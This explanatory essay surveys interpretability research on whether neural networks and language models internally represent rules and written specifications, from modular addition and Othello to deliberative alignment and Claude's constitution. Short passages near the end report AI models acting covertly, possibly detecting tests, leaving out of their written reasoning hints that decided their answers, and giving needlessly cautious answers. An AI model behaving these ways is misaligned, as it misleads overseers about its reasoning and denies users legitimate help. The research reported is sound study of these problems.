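Even without a trained map, several explanations of the same network can pass the tests. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every subset of units. They first took proposed algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Different algorithms passed, each in more than one place. They then looked for parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and found many, each with several valid interpretations. These explanations can't all be literal descriptions of one procedure, since they involve different steps.

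### Proposed standards

Philosophers debated a version of this problem decades before it arose for neural networks. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, almost any system carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect that debate to the present one and argue that the way forward is through generalisation and prediction. A mapping explains little if it only fits known cases, but it is harder to dismiss if it also correctly predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs.

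Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on sentences with another set. Their maps did generalise to new sentences that used familiar names. The new inputs therefore have to differ in a way that a memorising map couldn't handle, so researchers need to consider what the map might have memorised.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, write the standards down as axioms. They treat an explanation as a program with one step for each part of the network, along with translations from activations to the program's symbols and back. For nearly all inputs:

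- each step of the program, given the network's own translated activations, must agree with the network's next activations
- the program must still agree with the network after running all its steps up to that point
- replacing any one part of the network with the matching step must leave the output unchanged
- replacing everything up to any point must also leave the output unchanged.

The second and fourth requirements matter because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. They concluded that its first layer reads the formula clause by clause and its second checks possible assignments of true and false, of which there are 32. The axioms improve on showing a few successful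 examples, but these four don't limit how complicated the translations may be, so a translation could itself perform the computation attributed to the network. The researchers say the axioms may not be sufficient.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should be falsifiable and should match the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. If they are right, the results of Méloux and colleagues mean that current tests often can't identify it.

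In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use a newer approach to test whether two networks work the same way, without naming the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then check how well a linear transformation can turn one variant's activations into another's. If the two networks use different methods, variants of the same network should resemble each other more closely than they resemble variants of the other. If the networks use the same method, this should happen only about half the time. The score runs from 0 for different methods to 1 for the same method.

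The researchers checked the score on networks whose methods they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms used sorting and two used counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On sentences like the one about Ann and Bob, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 and pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, while pairs with one model from each family scored 0.13. Other researchers had already found that the two families solve this task differently.

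Researchers could test whether a trained network represents a rule by comparing it with a network built by hand to follow that rule. A high similarity score would be informative even if nobody could say where the trained network keeps the rule. But the comparison depends on knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and two networks that use the same method might get a low score if their encodings are curved differently.

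### Why failing to find a rule proves little

A positive result is strongest when several tests agree. A shared internal cause very probably produces some of the behaviour if a simple map finds a variable, swapping its value has the predicted effects on new kinds of input, removing it damages the behaviour and little else, and the same procedure fails on an untrained network. That cause may not produce all of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that identified mechanisms typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, and the rest may include the rare cases that matter most.

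A negative result has many more possible causes. A probe can fail because it is too simple, has too few examples, or reads the wrong layer. A swap can fail because the variable lies in a direction that the permitted maps exclude. The researcher may also have guessed the wrong steps. A network that adds *b* and *c* first will fail a test for *a* + *b*, even though it follows the rule *a* + *b* + *c* perfectly. Most rules can be carried out in many ways, and a test usually covers only one.

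How much a failure should count depends on how often the method succeeds when the rule is there. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a network contains a certain mechanism. The method finds such mechanisms 40% of the time when they exist, and reports one wrongly 5% of the time when they don't. A positive result raises the chance to 89%, but a negative one lowers it only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 39\%$$

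If the method found 95% of the mechanisms that exist, the same negative result would lower the chance to 5%.

Researchers seldom know this detection rate for a large language model, but they can estimate it on networks whose mechanisms they know. Training with swaps can build a chosen algorithm into a network, as in the true-or-false example, and Sun and Toneva wrote theirs by hand. An inspector could hide such networks among ordinary ones and count how many the method finds. This would probably overestimate the rate, because a designed mechanism is likely to be tidier, and so easier to find, than one learned in training.

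## What was found inside networks trained on a known rule

When researchers train a small network on data generated from a rule they chose, they know exactly what the network should have learned. If training ever causes a network to represent a rule internally, that representation should be easiest to find in networks like these. Most of the best-known experiments of this kind date from 2022 to 2024, but researchers were still disputing and extending them in 2026.

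### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, or give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on most of the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

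The trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. A clock face with 12 hours shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them by the rules of school trigonometry:

$$\cos(300° + 150°) = \cos 300° \cos 150° - \sin 300° \sin 150° = -0.43 + 0.43 = 0$$

$$\sin(300° + 150°) = \sin 300° \cos 150° + \cos 300° \sin 150° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1$$

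A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 give an angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The right answer scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle the nearest wrong answers would score less than 0.002 lower than the right one. Adding a second circle, with steps of 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap, because 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it. Over both circles the right answer totals 2, and no other answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, each with its own step size, or *frequency*.

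They tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, and removing everything except those five made them better. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 each closely followed waves of a single frequency. A small set of shared components therefore produces the answers for all pairs, and no part of the network contains a statement of the rule, which makes this one of the clearest known cases of tacit representation.

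The same tools showed that the network memorised its examples until about pass 1,400. The circles then took shape until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on the unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. For thousands of passes, a tester would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples, although much of the general mechanism was already there.

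*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same waves in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, and confirmed by changing the weights that high accuracy depends on them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's learned frequencies to its random starting weights. The waves' ability to do the sum doesn't explain why training finds them, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) looks for the explanation in the statistics of the training data.

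### Clocks, pizzas and a dispute over sameness

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks that added modulo 59 without error. One used ordinary *attention*, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on each of the others. The other used fixed attention that weighted every token equally.

They concluded that the first network adds angles, as above, and that the second averages the two points. They named these methods the Clock and the Pizza. On the 12-hour face, the point halfway between 10 and 5 is at 225° and the point halfway between 1 and 2 is at 45°, so both lie on one line through the centre. Every other pair that adds to 3 modulo 12 also has its midpoint on that line, so the network can get the answer from the line.

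This method fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. No two of the network's 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite give weak signals. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three it got 91.4%, while the Clock network got 100% with the same number.

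Stronger attention favoured Clocks, and wider layers favoured Pizzas. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

Two papers from 2025 deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, liken the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the same way, each frequency in a network favours a group of possible answers, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

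In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the Clock network added angles, its combined points should lie on a ring. Instead they filled a disc, as averages of points on a ring do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the researchers conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

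Their evidence against two separate methods is strong for networks whose units follow simple waves. Their proofs assume such units, though, so the proofs don't explain the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles. The claim of a universal algorithm is also weaker than it sounds, because more networks fit the description "combine several periodic clues" than fit "add the angles". Whichever side is right, all the networks that anyone has managed to explain use shared components for every pair, rather than a separate answer for each.

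### Skipping the intermediate states

Researchers were extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, as Barez and colleagues recount. A recurrent network has to update an internal state after each symbol, so that state was a natural place to look for such a machine. A transformer instead processes all the symbols together in a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of symbols.

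Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the state of 19 machines through 100 random inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences when the network had enough layers. No network had the 100 layers needed to process one input per layer.

Shuffling cups shows how a network can avoid going step by step. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. Step by step, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The first two swaps together move the front cup to the back, and so do the last two. Moving the front cup to the back twice turns ABC into CAB. This method takes two rounds of combining instead of four steps, and the orders BAC and CBA are never computed. For 100 swaps,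 it takes seven rounds.

Some machines allow even shorter shortcuts. To decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a transformer can count them in one layer and then look up whether the count is odd. But it may learn the lookup only for counts it has seen in training. About one in two billion random strings of 100 symbols has 80 or more 1s, and these networks trained on at most a million strings. Their accuracy fell on strings with unusual numbers of 1s and on longer strings, while recurrent networks made no mistakes on either.

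Liu and colleagues inspected few of their networks and didn't claim to know which shortcuts the networks had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied that question using shuffles of three and five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, trained language models on 90% of them and examined the models with probes and by replacing activations. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles, as in the cup example. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. After an even number of swaps, for example, three cups can be in only three of their six possible orders. These models then found the exact order by combining shuffles. The researchers found no sign of models that worked step by step.

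The two kinds of model did about equally well on sequences as long as those in training, but their performance differed on longer ones. Models that first worked out whether a shuffle was odd or even kept getting that part right after they had started to get the order wrong. Models that only combined shuffles generally stayed accurate at greater lengths.

Li and colleagues first worked out what several possible methods would look like inside the models. If they had looked only for signs that the models derived each order from the previous one, they would have found none and might have wrongly concluded that the models had no general method.

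### Beliefs about a hidden source

In the cup task, the shuffles fully determine the order, but in other tasks a predictor often can't be sure of the state and can only assign probabilities. Suppose a source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts listening at an unknown point hears a 1. This is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next symbol has a two-thirds chance of being a random bit and a one-third chance of being the fixed 0. If the observer then hears another 1, it must be the random bit, so the next symbol must be 0.

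Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle. For some sources, including this one, these points form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they fitted the map to activations paired with the wrong beliefs, the mapped points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not created the pattern.

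Their second source emits two random bits, then a bit that records whether they differ. An observer of this source can hold different beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The transformer represented many of these beliefs differently. Distances between ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between its representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

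These results came from a kind of probe, so they didn't show whether the network used the beliefs. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer for the second task that predicts perfectly but doesn't store the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require the linear pattern, though training tends to produce it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a way for attention to update the beliefs.

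The strongest evidence that networks use their internal representations comes from *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained transformers on sequences from two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented beliefs about each agent in separate parts of their activations. The researchers then replaced the activations for one agent's state with those from a different sequence, and calculated what an ideal observer with the altered beliefs would predict. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the ideal observer's. Partial swaps produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its predictions from the beliefs.

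Separate beliefs also require fewer numbers than a joint belief. For a system of five independent parts with three hidden states each, a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while separate beliefs take ten. Ehrlich and colleagues found this kind of reduction in their networks. However, they could not steer every process they tried by swaps, and all the sources in this line of work are tiny compared with natural language.

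### The board inside the Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips lines of the opponent's discs. Which moves are legal depends on the colour of the discs already there. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated games. Its training data listed the moves in each game without showing the board, yet only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

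Only non-linear probes could accurately read the board from the network's activations. The best of them were wrong on under 2% of squares, while linear probes were wrong on about 20%. The researchers then altered the activations so that a probe would read a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that linear probes also work if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. The network predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose it uses +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc is then +1 before black's moves and −1 before white's, so no fixed weighted sum can pick out black discs. The earlier non-linear probes could take account of whose turn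 it was, so they had in effect been converting the network's linear encoding of ownership into colour.

Shai and colleagues give a reason to expect a network trained on game moves to represent the board. In a game where nothing is hidden, the current position determines which moves can follow, so an ideal predictor's belief state is just the position.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, published in 2024 by a group that included Adam Karvonen, reports that the network works out the board using units that each apply a small local rule. One kind of rule uses the last move and whether certain squares beside it are occupied to infer that the discs there have been flipped. Such rules are often right but not always, and the network adds up the outputs of many of them.

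The interventions show that the Othello network's moves depend on a shared internal representation of the board. But the rule for flipping discs seems to have no single counterpart in the network and to be spread over many overlapping partial rules. This fits Fodor's view that a system must represent its data but not necessarily its rules.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

The rule for addition is just as well known, although language models are not trained only to add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models, including GPT-J and Llama 3, and traced their answers on short sums to a small share of units, most of which respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 47 + 35, one unit might boost all answers between 70 and 90, another all answers that end in 2, and a third all answers above 80. All three boost 82, though no unit computes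 the sum. When the researchers disabled the units for one pattern, accuracy fell most on the sums it applied to.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" describes language models' method of arithmetic as a bag of heuristics and contrasts it with an algorithm. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because a network that adds modulo 113 also combines clues that each leave several possible answers. Its clues are regular and together cover every pair of numbers, while a language model's are a mixed collection that misses some sums. Each heuristic still works for many sums, so the language models haven't memorised each answer separately.

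Evidence from 2026 suggests more sharing of mechanisms across tasks than Nikankin and colleagues' phrase implies. *Parasite Features*, discussed earlier, found that Llama 3.1 8B hardly needed a supposed "carry" variable, which is evidence against its using the schoolbook procedure. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found the same model using one base-10 addition mechanism for many tasks. It uses this mechanism even for months, weekdays and hours, which researchers had expected it to add on separate circles because it represents them that way.

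Both findings can be true, because Feucht and colleagues examined which tasks use the machinery, while Nikankin and colleagues examined how such machinery works. A bag of heuristics that handles prices, months and hours is a common cause of all those answers, even if no part of it resembles the procedure taught in schools. These models are small and old by now, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well current models add.

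### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can also perform nearly perfectly without having learned the structure that generated its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a starting point and a destination, the networks almost always proposed turns that were possible on the real streets. Probes could usually read the taxi's current location from the activations.

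The researchers then applied the test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. A street map reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles and some passing over other streets.

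The fault affected behaviour when a network was forced to take detours. When researchers overrode 1% of the turns chosen by a network trained on shortest routes, replacing them with other legal turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. About a third of 40-turn journeys would include at least one override, so if the journeys were about that long, the network hardly ever recovered from one.

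In 2025 Vafa and colleagues published a similar study of planets, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted positions very accurately. Newton's law, which generated the orbits, says that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and distance apart:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Next they gave the network some further training to predict the forces themselves. Its predictions were poor, and when a program searched for a formula to describe them, the result looked nothing like Newton's. The program also found different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

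A good objection to concluding that the network lacked the rule is that it may have followed a different rule that fits the same orbits, as in Quine's problem of two grammars. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. A network could likewise predict planets' positions from the facts that they move in ellipses and sweep out equal areas in equal times, without representing any force. The changing formulas are harder to explain this way, because a network that computed forces by one wrong law should have produced roughly the same wrong formula each time. The study therefore gives good evidence that the network had no single force law it could apply to a new task, and weaker evidence that it had no compact description of orbits.

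This objection doesn't apply to the taxi study, because the fault appeared in the task itself. Each network only had to continue a route, and it failed once the route became unusual.

### What makes a single mechanism more likely

Varied training data is the condition with the most support. Vafa and colleagues also trained a taxi network on random walks through the city, and it handled detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games did much better on their tests than one trained on championship games, where good players avoid most of the bad moves that the rules allow. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so training on them doesn't penalize a network for getting that wrong.

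Variety wasn't enough to remove every fault, though. The reconstructed map with the impossible streets came from the network trained on random walks.

A second condition is that training must penalise memorising. Nanda and colleagues used *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, so that only those that help reduce the network's errors persist. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using the circles. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalise, and without any such penalty it never did. More data also helped. When the network trained on a large enough share of the pairs, its accuracy on seen and unseen pairs improved together. The penalty on hard-to-compress activations that Sheppard and colleagues used for division modulo 97 probably works in a similar way.

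Earlier training can also affect which mechanism a model learns. Li and colleagues trained models to say whether the number of swaps was odd or even before training them on the full shuffling task, and the models then used that distinction as their first step. Untrained models that first learned to predict artificial documents, made from the same symbols but grouped by topic, always learned to combine shuffles instead. Predicting random symbols had no such effect. Without any steering, GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, so the task alone was not enough to predict which one a given model would learn. In some cases, the order of the training examples determined the mechanism.

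Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output each intermediate state as text and to attend mainly to recent symbols. These networks worked step by step and stayed accurate on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. Each step needs only the last state and the next symbol, a combination that training covered many times, whereas the shortcut needs a total that may never have appeared in training.

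The shortcut for odd and even also shows that a shared mechanism may still contain a part that learned its cases separately. The part that totals the 1s works the same way for every string, so disabling it would ruin all the answers at once, and the network would pass the tests for a common cause. But the next part learned which totals are odd one total at a time, and it fails on any total that was missing from training. A researcher who finds a shared mechanism therefore still has to check how each stage handles values that weren't in the training data.

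## Language models and specifications written as text

The networks that learned Othello and taxi routes received data that followed a rule, but not the rule itself. Developers can also give a language model a rule as a sentence, either in the *prompt*, the text that the model reads before it answers, or in the text they train it on. Or they can train the model only on examples of the right behaviour. These options roughly match Bayle's three cases.

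### From an instruction to an internal state

A transformer can look back at an instruction in its prompt, such as "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt", so it doesn't have to condense the instruction. But in 2023 and 2024, groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd found that models do condense a task into a compact state, at least when the prompt conveys the task through examples such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago". Hendel's group called this state a *task vector*, and Todd's called it a *function vector*.

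Todd's method looks at attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. The method has three steps:

1. Take prompts for a task that the model gets right, and average each head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago and the task is no longer clear. Put one head's average output back, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
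3. Pick the heads that help most across all the tasks, usually 20 of them, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

Writing *ā<sub>h</sub>* for the average output of head *h* on task *t*, and *A* for the chosen heads, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Adding the vector for capitals to the activations while the model reads "Egypt" on its own makes "Cairo" a much likelier answer.

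Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method from examples to written instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They tested several small models, mostly from the Llama family, on about 50 simple tasks. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the instruction's vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. So a model can turn a written instruction into an internal state that helps it do the task when the text is absent.

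That state depends on how the model received the task. The 20 attention heads that mattered most for instructions and the 20 that mattered most for examples had seven in common in the models with 3 billion weights and four in those with 8 billion. Davies's conditions require a common cause for all inputs of the same type. By that standard, "name the capital" has largely different causes depending on whether the prompt states the task or shows examples of it. Someone who monitored only the instruction heads might not notice the same task when it was given through examples. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain may come from the larger size of the addition. Davidson and colleagues point out that their failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that there is none.

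Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied when the state forms. They gave OLMo-2 models pairs of tasks with the same question but different instructions, such as giving an adjective's comparative or its antonym. They copied the activations at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, into a prompt containing only a filler token and the question. The right answer moved up the model's ranking, so the model had condensed the instruction before it read the question.

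One instruction had two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The token with the most strong paths to the right answer was the first full stop, where the main instruction was already complete. Vectors formed from examples seem to depend more on the choice of token. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that they tend to work only when they come from certain tokens, such as the colon just before the answer, so someone inspecting a different token could miss them.

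Copying the activations of two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each one separately. A search that tests one layer at a time can therefore give a low score to a layer that matters a great deal in combination with another.

A probe could also tell from the activations which task an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy on 200 rewordings of each. Most rewordings of "state its antonym" probably contain the word "antonym", which makes this accuracy less impressive. The probe worked equally well on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that this training lets the state select which later parts of the network handle the question. Their smaller models used nearly the same heads in the early layers whatever the instruction, but different heads for different tasks in the later layers.

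Yet when Davidson and colleagues added vectors from instruction-trained models to the base versions, three of the base models did nearly as well as the trained ones. The later layers of those base models must already have been able to respond to such a vector. The two findings fit together if a base model represents which instruction it was given, but in a form that has little effect on its later layers.

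What the vector contains is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a vector formed from examples is a weighted sum of those examples, which would make it more like an average case than a statement of a rule. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, obtained a vector for an instruction by subtraction:

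$$v = h(\text{question with instruction}) - h(\text{question alone})$$

Adding the result made models keep better to requirements such as an output format.

Formats and capitals are easy to summarise. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the usual methods fail on a language of nested brackets, because its long-range structure "admits no compact summary". A company's code of conduct, with its many clauses and exceptions, may be more like the bracket language. The experiments that found compact states used short instructions and small models, so they are weak evidence about how a current model handles twenty pages of policy.

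### Encoded but not followed

A model's activations can clearly reflect an instruction that the model then ignores. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the activations of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, which are now very old, that predicts whether the model will follow an instruction. On new tasks, their probe ranked a random success above a random failure 74% to 88% of the time, but on new kinds of instruction it did little better than chance. The probe had therefore not found a general signal of instruction-following, and even where it worked, it tracked whether the model would succeed, not what the instruction said.

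A better-controlled study, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), concerns rules that a situation implies. For example, when asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash just down the road, most leading models in early 2026 answered "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman wrote 100 scenarios of this kind in several versions, including one that leaves the constraint implicit, one that states it, and one that removes it, for example by saying that the person only wants to buy a voucher.

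A linear probe distinguished the implicit version from the one without the constraint 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers then copied the final token's activations from the version that states the constraint into the implicit one. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. It made little difference in scenarios without the constraint, so the copied activations weren't simply carrying the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, the odds hardly changed.

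Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint but doesn't use it in making the decision. This is plausible, though the probe may have picked up a pattern in how the researchers edited the scenarios, and the model may use the information at another token or layer. If Li and colleagues are right, the model lacks even a tacit representation of the constraint as a rule of conduct, because the information doesn't cause the behaviour.

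Seven of the 14 models had the opposite fault. They often gave the cautious answer even after the constraint was removed, which made them 11 to 33 points less accurate. Some of their correct answers to the original questions therefore came from habit. Telling models to list preconditions before answering made this worse. On average, such prompts raised accuracy by about four points on the original scenarios but lowered it by about 40 on those without the constraint. Models that had mentioned a prerequisite tended to act on it whether or not it applied.

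*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found a similar gap in decisions about whether to use an outside tool. On arithmetic, probes could often detect whether the model needed a tool, but the model's behavior frequently did not match that need.

Training can narrow such gaps. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies robot controllers that predict both their actions and what the robot will see next. If a scene contains only one thing worth grasping, the controller can succeed without using its instructions, so training doesn't teach it to use them. The controller was then trained on the same scene with different instructions, such as grasping the red cup in one demonstration and the green cup in another. Afterwards, a probe could read the intended target more accurately and in more layers, and the robot succeeded more often on instructions whose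 target the probe read well. This link between probe accuracy and success is a correlation, but it agrees with the taxi and Othello results on varied data.

### Training a model to recall its policy

A rule in the prompt disappears when someone deletes the prompt. *OpenAI's Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to move the text into the model itself, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

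1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy into the prompt, and have the model reason about a request and answer it. Keep the good results, as judged by a second model that can see the policy.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model, still with access to the policy, scores new answers.

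In the third step, the model must recall what it could previously read. In one of OpenAI's samples, o1 detects a user's disguised request for help avoiding the police, considers what the policy says about advice on breaking the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at not refusing harmless ones.

This is close to the hospital's rule-reader, except that the model writes out the rule from memory each time and can get it wrong. It could also write about the policy without relying on it to reach a verdict. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how other researchers reproduce the method by training a weaker model on a stronger model's reasoning about the policy. A student model trained this way might learn both to cite a policy and to give its teacher's verdicts, without the citations affecting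 the verdicts.

The direct test would be to alter the recalled policy partway through the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. A related experiment gives some reason for doubt, because it found that written reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The experiment didn't measure how often reasoning includes a rule that had no effect on the answer.

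Reciting principles may still help in new situations. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the method to teach o3 a short set of principles against acting covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests, although part of the drop may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested.

OpenAI's safety policies are general, but companies that use models as agents often have long procedures of their own, such as rules for when to issue a refund and who must approve it. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) argues that research on deliberative alignment has neglected these procedures, and tries to train them into the model as well.

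### The constitution and the recovered text

OpenAI contrasts its method with *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and later judges which of two answers fits them better. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers and judgements. According to OpenAI, this model never receives the principles themselves.

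That description no longer fits Anthropic's practice. In late November 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss noticed that the model could produce parts of a long document about its character and values. Weiss gave several copies of the model the opening of the text, had them continue it, and kept the passages on which enough copies agreed. The recovered text was thousands of words long. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document, that Anthropic had trained the model on that document, and that most of the recovered versions were fairly faithful to it.

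Opus 4.5 had therefore stored the text of a specification, though perhaps only as the patchwork stores the privacy policy on its disk. A model's ability to continue a document from its opening lines shows that its weights store the text, but not that the text, or anything derived from it, affects whether the model answers a question about Mrs Hale.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a longer version as Claude's constitution. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly describes the character and judgement that Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and explains why. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude helps to produce training data from it, including material that teaches the constitution's content, conversations in which it is relevant, and rankings of possible answers. Because the model learns both the text and many examples of acting on it, its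 good behaviour doesn't show which of the two caused that behaviour.

Other experiments train a model only on descriptions of a behavior. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that replies in German. The training included no German replies from Pangolin. When the researchers later asked a model to respond as Pangolin, it could do so in German. This worked only if the training had included many rewordings of each description. A model trained on a single wording, however often repeated, seems able to recite the description but not to act on it.

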